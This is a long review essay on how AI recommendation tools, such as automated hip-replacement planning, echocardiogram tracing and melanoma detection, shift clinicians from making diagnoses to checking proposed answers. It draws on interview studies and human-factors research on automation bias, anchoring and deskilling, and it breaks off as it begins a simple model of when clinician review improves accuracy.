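# From diagnostician to verifier: how AI recommendations change clinical decision-making

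## What changes when software proposes the answer first

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to help a clinician make a decision. For a long time it mostly gave reminders and warnings, such as an alert that two drugs interact. Newer programs often propose the answer itself, whether a diagnosis, a treatment, or a complete plan for an operation. A recommendation tool makes such a proposal for a particular patient, and the clinician may then accept, change or reject it.

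Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, reviewed 73 papers on artificial intelligence in orthopaedics, the surgery of bones and joints, and concluded that the evidence supports "augmentation": the software assists, while the surgeon keeps the authority to decide and the accountability for the result. But deciding can mean working out an answer or judging one the software has already proposed, and these are different tasks. Planning a hip replacement illustrates the difference.

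### One hip replacement, planned twice

A total hip replacement swaps a worn joint for an artificial one: a cup in the socket of the pelvis, a stem inside the thigh bone, and a ball that joins them. The parts come in fixed sizes. A badly chosen part can leave one leg longer than the other, dislocate, crack the bone or work loose, so surgeons use X-rays or a CT scan to choose sizes and positions before the operation.

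Huo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Value of 3D preoperative planning for primary total hip arthroplasty*, describe how a person plans a hip replacement from a CT scan using Mimics, a general program for building 3D models from scans. The planner selects bone by its brightness and separates the pelvis from the thigh bone with editing tools. The planner then measures the front-to-back width of the socket, loads a digital copy of a cup of about that width, and shifts it and tries other sizes in several views until the cup sits against the socket's walls. The planner fits the stem against the hard outer layer of the thigh bone in the same way, and the cup determines which ball to use. The whole process took 32 minutes on average.

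Now the same scan goes into AIHIP, a Chinese planning program. Neural networks outline the bones and locate landmarks on them. The software levels the pelvis, calculates the difference in leg length, picks a cup from a database of real implants and places it at preset angles (40 degrees of sideways opening, 20 degrees of forward tilt). It then picks a matching stem and ball, and draws the X-ray the surgeon could expect to see after the operation. The surgeon can adjust the placement. Planning takes just under four minutes on average.

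In some accounts, the software leaves more to the surgeon. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Preoperative Planning System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the program prepares the 3D model, and two surgeons then decide the size and position of the parts on it while watching a simulation of the result.

How much time the software saves depends heavily on what it is compared with. Chen and colleagues, whose author list includes the software's manufacturer, report that preparing a scan took under two minutes automatically and 185 minutes by hand. The manual figure looks high, since Huo and colleagues finished entire plans in the same manual program in about half an hour. Chen's team also used the hand-drawn outlines to train the networks, which probably required more care than a routine plan does. Most surgeons never planned on CT. They laid templates of the implants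 over an X-ray, which took three minutes in Huo's study and seven in Chen's, in both cases about a minute less than planning with the software. For those surgeons, the software saves no time, but it gives them a three-dimensional plan for roughly the same effort and changes the kind of work they do.

The plans are fairly good. Huo and colleagues compared the planned sizes for 59 hips with the sizes implanted by a surgeon who had not seen the plans. The AI-based plan matched the cup size exactly in 44 hips, the manual 3D plan in 42 and the X-ray template in 24. Taghavi, Salmani and colleagues (2026) pooled the later literature in *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty* and found that the odds of an exact cup match were about four times as high with AI assistance as with X-ray templates. However, every AI study came from China,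 and 13 of the 15 used AIHIP. This work uses the size the surgeon implanted as its reference standard, which is the answer a study treats as correct when it scores a tool or a clinician. That size is itself a judgement, and another surgeon might have chosen differently.

For anyone who has to approve such plans, the breakdown by diagnosis is more useful. In hips with dysplasia, where the socket has developed too shallow, the AI-based plan matched the implanted cup in only 8 of 16 cases, compared with 36 of 43 other cases.

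| Step | Planning by hand on CT | Planning from a software draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the bones, mark landmarks, level the pelvis | Planner | Software |
| Measure leg length and socket | Planner | Software |
| Choose sizes and positions | Planner, by repeated fitting | Software proposes, surgeon may adjust |
| Check that the scan suits the task | Happens in the course of drawing | Separate new task |
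| Check outlines, landmarks, sizes and angles | Happens in the course of drawing | Separate new task |
| Accept, edit or reject the proposal | Does not arise | New task |
| Record the reason for a change | Does not arise | New task |
| Decide whether to operate; measure and adjust during surgery | Surgeon | Surgeon |

Most of the new tasks in the table used to happen as part of planning by hand. Someone tracing a socket by hand will notice if the scan stops too high or a metal screw has blurred the edge, but someone who receives a finished plan has to check for these problems separately. Standards for an adequate scan also vary. Huo and colleagues scanned from the upper pelvis to at least ten centimetres below the lesser trochanter, a bump near the top of the thigh bone, while *AI-assisted direct anterior approach versus posterolateral approach in total hip arthroplasty* (2025) describes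 a low-dose scan of just the hip and knee on the side of the operation. Several people can share the work of checking the output. In the knee-replacement workflow of *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* (2026), a surgeon and engineers review the proposed bone cuts together before confirming them.

If the surgeon disagrees, the result is an override, meaning that the clinician rejects or replaces the tool's output. An override may be right or wrong, and nobody can tell later which it was unless the clinician records a reason. Some prescribing software requires one. In the simulated system used in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), users had to enter a reason to prescribe a drug against an alert.

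### Who looks first

The hip plan is one of several ways to divide work between clinician and tool. These arrangements differ mainly in when the clinician sees the tool's answer, and radiology has the most settled terms for them.

In a second-opinion arrangement, the clinician reads the images and reaches a conclusion before opening the tool's output. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (2024). One example is the lung-nodule detector in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, which is certified for use after the physician's own reading. With simultaneous display, the radiologist sees the tool's marks on the image while interpreting it. A guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial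 intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), notes several studies in which simultaneous display was faster than a second opinion but very slightly less accurate, though it calls the evidence limited.

An AI-first draft reverses the order, so that the tool reads the case first and the clinician then reviews its findings. In the breast-screening experiment of *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists received mammograms on which a colleague or an AI model had already marked suspicious spots. They could confirm or dismiss each mark, or add new ones. The European guide stated in 2023 that no AI first reader in its field was yet licensed for clinical use. Surgical planning changed earlier. In *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe hip operations from 2019 onwards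 in which the surgeon started from an automatically generated plan.

The last arrangement is the pre-filled report or plan, where the draft already has the form of the final document. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (2026) includes the example of chest X-ray reports that generative AI writes for a radiologist to edit. This arrangement also covers the default plan, a surgical plan that software or a manufacturer supplies for approval.

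Whether a clinician becomes a verifier depends on whether she or the software answers first. When the software gives a second opinion, she checks it against her own answer, so a disagreement is easy to see. When the software drafts first, she forms her judgement with the proposal in view, and it takes deliberate effort to ask what she would have concluded without it. A pre-filled document goes further, because it is complete even if she does nothing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) lists interfaces that invite acceptance by default, without requiring a justification, among the conditions that make overreliance worse. Simultaneous display falls between the two orders, since some readers will search the image first and others will go straight to the marks. The two orders are usually called clinician-first and AI-first, and trials such as *From Tool to Teammate* now compare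 workflows of this kind.

### When measuring becomes checking a measurement

The same change occurs in echocardiography, the ultrasound examination of the heart, which hospitals perform all day. A sonographer records the images and takes the measurements, and a cardiologist interprets them. One central measurement is the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. The sonographer gets it by tracing the chamber's inner border on the screen.

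He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, gave cardiologists 3,495 examinations with tracings already drawn by either software or a sonographer. The source was assigned at random, and the cardiologists did not know which it was. They changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the software's cases and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The cardiologists' job barely changed, since they had always reviewed someone else's tracing. Their median time per case was 54 seconds with the software's tracings and 64 with the sonographers'. Using the software also eliminated the two minutes a sonographer spent tracing.

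The trial also shows that a low rate of corrections can mean either that the first tracing was good or that it strongly influenced the cardiologist. In the software group, the cardiologists' final figure differed by an average of 2.8 points from that of the tracing they had been shown, but by 6.3 points from the figure another cardiologist had given for the same examination in routine care. He and colleagues attribute this gap to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgement. The gap was much the same when a sonographer had drawn the tracing (3.8 and 7.2 points), so anchoring does not depend on the use of software. The software's tracings do seem to have been better than the sonographers', because the final figures in the software group were also closer to the earlier, independent ones.

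Outside a trial, sonographers can use such software themselves, and their work then shifts from measuring to checking. Heo, Lee and Chang (2026) call this "active verification" in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*. They cite a Japanese randomised trial with four sonographers and 585 examinations, in which the software cut the average examination from 14.3 minutes to 13.0 while the number of measurements rose 3.4-fold. This leaves many more measurements to check in slightly less time.

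Clinicians also need something to check the software's answer against. Heo and colleagues list what a clinician can inspect: the outline of the chamber, the traced curves of blood velocity, the image quality, a confidence score, and an explicit warning that the analysis failed. A model that goes straight from raw video to "severe narrowing of the aortic valve" provides no outline or curve. The cardiologist can still re-measure the valve from scratch, but then the tool has saved no work.

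### Checking, and seeming to check

*Verification* means testing a proposed answer against the patient's data and one's own judgement before acting on it. A cardiologist verifies when she plays the video, sees that the software's outline cuts across the heart muscle, and redraws it. *Passive verification* means approving a proposed answer after looking at it, without forming or testing a judgement of one's own. The same cardiologist verifies passively if she reads through a pre-filled report, finds nothing odd, and signs it.

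An observer would struggle to tell these apart. Lyell and colleagues describe human-factors studies in which people opened all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log of opened screens is therefore weak evidence that a clinician checked the advice. The clinician's own sense of having been careful may not help either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports a study of difficult eye cases in which doctors grew more confident with AI support even when it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

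Passive verification is also hard to detect from outcomes, because it often leads to the right decision. In the data from Huo and colleagues, a surgeon who approved every proposed cup size without checking it would have agreed with the implanted size in 44 of 59 hips. Checking could have made a difference only in the other 15, and no one could have caught some of those mismatches on screen, because bone quality and soft-tissue tension only become clear during the operation. In the series from Lu and colleagues, the surgeon reviewed 95 plans and accepted all of them as generated, yet the implanted cup matched the plan exactly in only about six cases in ten. The approvals alone don't show whether the surgeon checked the plans carefully.

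*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment in which general practitioners chose the right drug for a patient, then switched to a wrong one after software recommended it. *Automation complacency* is the habit of monitoring a machine too little because one expects it to be right, and it grows with a tool's good record. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually dependable system that assesses a patient unlike those it was trained on and confidently reports a low risk of cancer, after which a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. The paper adds that people are least likely to catch such errors when they are handling several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

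The resulting mistakes are of two kinds. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning* summarises a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. When the alert system failed to flag that drug, students overlooked it more often than with no alert system.

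### What the checking has to achieve

Having a clinician check a tool's answers is safer than using the tool alone only if the clinician changes the answers that are wrong. The question for the rest of this report is whether clinicians catch enough of the tool's errors to justify the wrong overrides, the time spent checking and any loss of skill.

Telling clinicians to be suspicious of AI recommendations will lead them to override more of them, and they will sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. There is already some evidence that clinicians trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model distinguished abnormal from normal chest X-rays better than 78% of them. Giving the radiologists the model's output did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar attributed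 this to "automation neglect", meaning that they gave the output less weight than it deserved.

Time also limits how thoroughly surgeons can check a recommendation. A surgeon could verify a hip plan beyond doubt by making a second one by hand, but would lose the half hour that the software saved. The slowest effect to appear is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Here, the ability at stake is the one clinicians need to check the tool's work. In *How Does AI Augment Surgeon Judgment and Creative Thinking Skills?*, an opinion piece that offers no data, the surgeons Weiman and Behrman (2026) repeat a warning that their colleagues could become "passive operators" and borrow Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. They worry about operations that depart from the plan when the surgeon never had to work through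 the alternatives.

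## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork: how clinicians describe and do the new task

Clinicians who have used recommendation tools often describe deciding first and then having the tool check them. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 people who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, the technicians who photograph patients' skin and screen it for suspicious spots. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools in the clinic or in research. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the group probably knows more about AI than most clinicians do.

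### Deciding first, then asking the tool

Many participants preferred to examine a spot and decide what they thought before they opened the tool's output. One melanographer said that she makes her decision and then turns on the AI for "a nice confirmation". She said it might catch something she had missed, but that this shouldn't happen if she had done her part properly. A general practitioner described organising the work so that every patient was examined with a dermatoscope, a skin magnifier, before anyone ran the AI analysis.

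Participants differed on what to do when the tool disagreed with them. One dermatologist would cut out a spot that still looked worrying even if the tool or a colleague called it benign. Participants also said they would re-examine a spot they had dismissed if the tool flagged it. A clinician who did both would use the tool only to become more cautious. Others hoped that a good second opinion could also spare patients some unnecessary biopsies. One dermatologist had switched off a program that detects changes between photographs because it circled every trivial difference, and had gone back to comparing the pictures by eye.

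When the tool's result matches their own diagnosis, clinicians mostly gain confidence. One dermatologist said this added confidence was the only thing the tool had changed. It is reasonable to feel more confident when a good tool gives the same result, but if clinician and tool miss the same melanoma, the clinician becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

Newer staff seem to rely on the tool more. Three experienced melanographers had noticed recent recruits leaning on it or using it as a guide, and another said that she had relied on it most when she started and still did. Participants disagreed about who should have the tool. Novices have the most to gain from accurate advice, but one dermatologist had come to think that only experts should use it, because only they can tell when to ignore its stranger decisions. Training is also a problem, because participants said that people develop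 expertise by repeatedly making these decisions themselves.

### What acute-care staff mean by verifying

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at a hospital group in Atlanta. They also interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses. In the survey, 31 clinicians called AI "helpful but supplementary" and 13 called it "transformative and essential". Only 22 of the 57 had ever used it in clinical practice.

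The interviewees responded to mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert they could opt into, and eight preferred one that didn't mention AI. But the paired alerts differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which feature people were choosing. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the alert design.

An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify", and explained that a recommendation had to make logical sense and have robust data behind it. A nurse who trusted AI "only 50%" described going through the reasoning again and applying it to the situation at hand. The nurse's method is full verification. Asking whether advice makes sense is a weaker test, because it will catch absurd recommendations but can miss wrong ones that are plausible.

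Trust also depended on how sick the patient was. Three-quarters of respondents would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Yet when five of the interviewees talked through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they saw the least need for AI in the simplest steps, choosing the first fluids and antibiotics, which a protocol largely settles. They were more open to it for later decisions about blood-pressure drugs and steroids. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a clinician could reasonably be more wary of following a tool when the stakes are high and also more interested in hearing a second opinion.

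### When the clinician has to reject the advice

A tool's design may affect whether anyone disputes its recommendations. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, interviewed 14 health professionals, 14 stroke survivors and six relatives in Germany and Switzerland in 2019 and 2020. None mentioned direct experience of medical AI, so they described expectations, prompted partly by a short description of a fictional patient.

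The researchers distinguished four roles for AI from these conversations, ranging from administrative assistant to fully autonomous system. Between these two are the assistive system, which sets out options for the clinician to weigh, and the advisory system, which makes a recommendation that the clinician must actively reject. Participants warned that clinicians might challenge an advisory system less often. One professional feared that eventually nobody would dare to hold an opinion of their own, and already saw signs of this in colleagues who order MRI scans even when they are sure of the diagnosis.

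Another clinician described a program already in use that monitors for irregular heart rhythms. This clinician never checks its output, has "no way of verifying" it, and would still take the blame for an error. The clinician knew of nothing the program had missed. That may well be because it works, but no one would know about a missed rhythm unless someone found it another way.

### Seniors and juniors on screen

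In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded both what clinicians did and what they said. Their program, AICare, uses a patient's records from many visits to estimate either the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis or the risk of early birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a summary written by a language model.

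Sixteen participants at hospitals in China, ranging from chief physicians to nurses and medical students, each judged ten past cases. They used AICare for five and a plain summary of the same kind of data for the other five. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong.

Twelve participants provided usable screen recordings, nine of them classed as senior and three as junior.

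| Average per group | Senior (9) | Junior (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over points on the risk curve to read the values | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moving between past trends and current results | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Paging through the list of risk factors | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per case with AICare | 132 | 75 |
| Seconds per case without it | 114 | 111 |

The three differences in behaviour were statistically significant, but the changes in time were not. Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians practised "adversarial verification", probing the model's logic, while juniors used the display to support their own analysis.

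The study recorded only three juniors, and some of them may not have met its own definition of junior, which is five years' experience or less. Its tables place all three at one regional hospital, where only one of the eight participants, a resident, had that little experience. The other two were most likely the hospital's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years. If so, the recordings may show a difference between doctors and nurses as much as one between experts and beginners.

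It is also unclear whether the extra inspection helped. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy for only the eight participants at that hospital, who each judged five cases with AICare and five without. They were right in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%) with the tool and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619). Seniors did better with the tool and juniors did worse, but neither change was statistically significant. The figures also don't separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, the ones where checking should have mattered.

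Across all 16 participants, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale when they used the tool (p = 0.018), but there was no clear evidence that they were right more often.

In interviews, participants described rejecting the system when its reasoning was visibly wrong. One chief physician objected that the written summary had flagged digestive disease as a risk even though its value in the patient's record was zero. Participants were more receptive to reasoning that was unfamiliar but plausible. A kidney doctor who usually looked at albumin and potassium said that the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking", and that she would consult the literature about such a discrepancy. Doing so is a good habit, but clinicians may not have time for it in a busy clinic.

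### Disagreeing with the tool at work

A few researchers have watched clinicians use these tools on real patients. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) brought together 44 qualitative studies with 689 interviewees and 402 focus-group participants. Five of the studies combined interviews with ethnography (observing people in their own setting). None of the five was in surgery, so they can't show how a surgeon handles disagreement with a proposed plan.

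Lebovitz and colleagues spent 500 hours with radiologists in three departments, the most extensive observation in the synthesis. One department used AI to look for breast cancer, another to classify lung nodules and the third to estimate bone age from X-rays. All the tools were highly accurate, according to Kuo and colleagues, but only the radiologists looking for lung cancer really engaged with them. Others found it tedious to check every patient's output under time pressure and ended up "blowing off" the results. One radiologist could not see why the software had marked a patch of tissue that looked just like the normal tissue beside it.

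Dismissing a result without examining it is the opposite of passive verification. It is also understandable when a tool marks a scan without giving a reason, because investigating every unexplained mark could take longer than reading the scan without the tool. A radiologist in another study complained that having to double-check all of an AI's work would make it useless to him.

Jussupow and colleagues studied 14 radiologists at a German hospital that used AI to diagnose stroke. Some evaluated the tool's result whether or not it matched their own, others valued it as support when it agreed with them, and the rest saw no benefit in it. Valuing the tool for its agreement makes it seem better at catching errors than it is, because the user learns little from disagreements. Across the literature, Kuo and colleagues similarly found that many clinicians judged an AI's credibility by how often it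 matched their own opinion.

### What clinicians tell surveys

Throughout these interviews, clinicians worry about losing skills. A 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, a medical publisher, found that 74% of clinicians were concerned about deskilling, which it defined to include a reduced ability to identify inaccuracies (Fierce Healthcare, *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*). ThePrint, reporting on what appears to be the same survey of US healthcare workers, gives figures of 77% for physicians and 70% for nurses. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed nearly 1,700 doctors for 2026, according to its *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, and Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 88% were concerned about skill loss. These surveys show that the worry is widespread, but measuring any actual loss requires records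 of how clinicians perform.

In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians say they verify AI outputs, mostly by consulting databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by following the citations. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it has a commercial interest in that answer. Looking something up can confirm a general medical claim, such as the usual dose of a drug, but not whether a recommendation suits a particular patient, who may have failing kidneys or a poor-quality scan.

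Clinicians can describe their own intentions, workarounds and worries well. The dermatologist who turned off the change detector knows why. But clinicians can't report errors they never noticed, and one who verifies only passively could sincerely say that she checks what AI tells her. To find out how often clinicians fail to catch wrong advice, researchers have to give them advice that the researchers already know is wrong.

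### Has the job changed?

Participants in the studies that Kuo and colleagues reviewed described clinicians as "overseers" of AI and as intermediaries between it and the patient, which sounds like a verifier's job. Many of the clinicians interviewed about melanoma and acute care would reject that description, because they see the tool as an aid to a judgement they still make themselves.

Clinicians who say they are still diagnosticians have a good case. A dermatologist told Partridge and colleagues that the AI gets an image, whereas the doctor is looking at a patient with a hundred lesions and a set of risk factors. The clinician still takes the history, examines the skin and chooses which spots to investigate. Several experienced participants added that the tool rarely told them anything new. If they consult it only after deciding, it serves as a check on their decision, and they need to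 check its answer only when it disagrees with theirs.

Many people who describe AI as supplementary are making a prediction. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 35 of the 57 respondents had never used it in clinical practice, and 31 of the 44 studies in Kuo's synthesis concerned hypothetical tools. Kuo and colleagues found much in common between participants with and without direct experience, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. But the tools people had used were mostly additions to an examination the clinician would have done anyway. Few of these interviews concern software that produces a finished draft.

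The two sides are also partly answering different questions. "Supplementary" describes who makes the final decision, and almost everyone in these studies wants that to be the clinician. But clinicians' work can change even when they keep that authority, as it did with the generated hip plan.

In the interviews, the new melanographers show the clearest signs that the job has changed. They start from the tool's answer, while their older colleagues start by examining the skin. The new melanographers may also be the least likely to report a change, because those who have used the tool since they began training have no earlier way of working to compare it with.

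## Theory: why checking is hard and when it improves the decision

Engineers and psychologists were studying people who check machines long before hospitals had recommendation tools. Their field, human factors, developed around cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, where automatic controllers did the routine work and a person monitored them. Most of the explanations in medical papers for missed AI errors come from this research.

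### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. These tasks can be harder than the original job, and the operators get less practice at them.

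Part of Bainbridge's evidence came from operators of industrial processes. Experienced operators brought a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills of this kind fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

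She presented no experiment of her own, and her point about later generations was a prediction. The comparison of operators shows that experience matters, but it doesn't measure how quickly operators lose skill when they only monitor.

Bainbridge's other argument applies even to an operator whose skills are intact. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task" because, if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

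Surgeons are in a somewhat better position because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) makes the same point about diagnosis, where clinicians sense early signs that never enter the digital record. A surgeon who changes a hip plan because of how the patient stands is using information that was missing from the software's calculation. But if the surgeon and the software use the same scan, and the software reads it more accurately, Bainbridge's objection still holds.

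### Divided attention and rare errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had long treated as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays a central part in both. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. In that situation, it is reasonable to spend the least time watching a system that seems reliable. In automation bias, people who already have an answer may skip the remaining evidence, or look at it without taking it in. Both problems affect experts as well as novices.

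An experiment with a simulated process-control task helps to separate the two. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults with an aid that was right several times in a row. The aid then failed for the first time, giving some participants wrong advice and others none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than no advice. If participants had merely got out of the habit of diagnosing faults themselves, both failures should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The larger drop suggests that a specific wrong answer also misleads people.

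Rare errors make attention harder to sustain. Bainbridge cited classic studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she noted, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit doesn't apply to surgeons approving plans, because they aren't watching a display continuously. But rare errors probably still make them less attentive, since anyone who has approved 80 good plans will expect the next one to be good too.

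Distraction probably doesn't fully explain automation bias in medicine. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared studies from human factors and health care and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, interruptions did not affect errors from automation bias, although Lyell and colleagues had expected an increase. Planning operations in a quiet room is a good idea for other reasons, but this evidence suggests that surgeons would still accept some wrong plans there.

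### Why a careful look can fail

Anchoring can mislead even a clinician who is paying full attention. Suppose the software proposes a 54-millimetre cup. The surgeon studies the plan and asks whether 54 fits, which is easier than asking which size fits best. If 52 and 54 would both look acceptable on screen, she will approve whichever one the software proposed, so her approval is only weak evidence that it was the better size.

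In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts two ways of relying on a tool. In calibrated reliance, clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the tool, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and investigate any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors their judgement and they settle disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "metacognitive offloading" for a further step, in which clinicians stop judging for themselves whether the output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the patient. In practice this would look the same as passive verification.

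Errors that look like normal answers are also hard to catch. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Many AI tools don't fail obviously either, because their output has the same format and polish whether or not it is right. People also tend to defer to automated aids, which is why they easily overlook invented content, according to *Black Box Warning*, which discusses language models in the treatment of infections. In one of its examples, a model recommends starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a serious fungal disease. Most patients with HIV should start treatment promptly, so the recommendation sounds right unless the clinician knows about the exception.

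A written explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) cites research suggesting that explanations can make an output seem more rigorous than it is, so users examine it less. But it also found that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. An explanation may therefore be more useful to someone who already has an opinion.

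### When the check costs as much as the task

Lyell and Coiera's main contribution was the concept of *verification complexity*, the mental effort it takes to establish that a machine is wrong. Checking that a gauge is inside a marked band takes almost no effort, but checking a diagnosis may mean holding the symptoms, test results and several rival explanations in mind at once. In the studies they reviewed, bias in single tasks was associated with high verification complexity, and they concluded that bias depends on the mental load of the decision.

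The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Lyell and Coiera described the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. The medical students' results also don't fit the theory well, because complex prescribing tasks produced no more errors from automation bias than simple ones did. The complex tasks may not have been complex enough, or the theory may apply better to diagnosis than to prescribing.

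In a later analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded whether the students opened a drug reference that would have exposed the problem. Those who didn't open it made more errors, and fewer students opened it when they had faulty software than when they had none. The researchers did not assign students to check or not, so those who checked may simply have been better prescribers. Still, the software plausibly discouraged a check that would have helped.

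The work needed to check a tool's claim also depends on what the tool has claimed. If it marks a spot on a lung scan, the radiologist can look at that spot, but if it reports that the scan is clear, she can confirm this only by reading the whole scan, which is the task the tool was supposed to save her. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and the extra work of checking such advice may help explain why.

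Checking a computer's decisions sometimes makes performance worse. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with computer assistance, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She concluded that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. For a hip plan, this would mean showing the landmarks and measurements behind the proposed cup size, so that the surgeon can test one of them without redoing the plan.

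### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

*The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026), a commentary on AI in surgery, defines automation complacency as the gradual loss of manual skill and situational awareness in people who rely on automation. This definition combines complacency with loss of skill, which need different remedies. A surgeon can be complacent in her first week with a tool, when her skills are intact. Another may watch the tool anxiously but have lost the skill to tell when it is wrong. A reminder to check might help the first surgeon, but the second needs practice.

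Checking is also easier in surgical planning than in flying, because a plan doesn't change while someone checks it. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, and she worried about people who had to take over without that preparation. She ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A surgeon planning next week's operation could work under those conditions if the hospital gives her the time.

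Surgeons, however, get much worse feedback than plant operators. Someone controlling a process by hand often sees the result within seconds and can correct a mistake. A surgeon who approves a poorly chosen cup may learn about it months later, or never, and can't see how the patient would have done with another size. Plants also have target values that a display can show beside the actual ones, while a hip plan has no such target.

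The division of labour may also differ. Much of the human-factors evidence comes from supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person oversees it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera tested prescribing partly because nobody knew whether these findings would apply when the clinician does the task and software comments on it. A default plan is closer to supervisory control than a prescribing alert is, because the software produces a complete plan before the surgeon begins.

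Finally, people become complacent only when a machine has a good record, and a lot of hospital software doesn't have one. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), a paper on nursing, describes a nurse who receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. Theories of over-reliance don't predict this behaviour, and telling her to trust the machine less would make her more likely to dismiss alerts.

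### The arithmetic of checking

Poor checking matters more with some tools than with others. To see when a clinician's review improves on the tool's own answers, three quantities are enough:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right.
- *d* is the chance that the clinician turns a wrong output into a right decision.
- *f* is the chance that the clinician turns a right output into a wrong decision.

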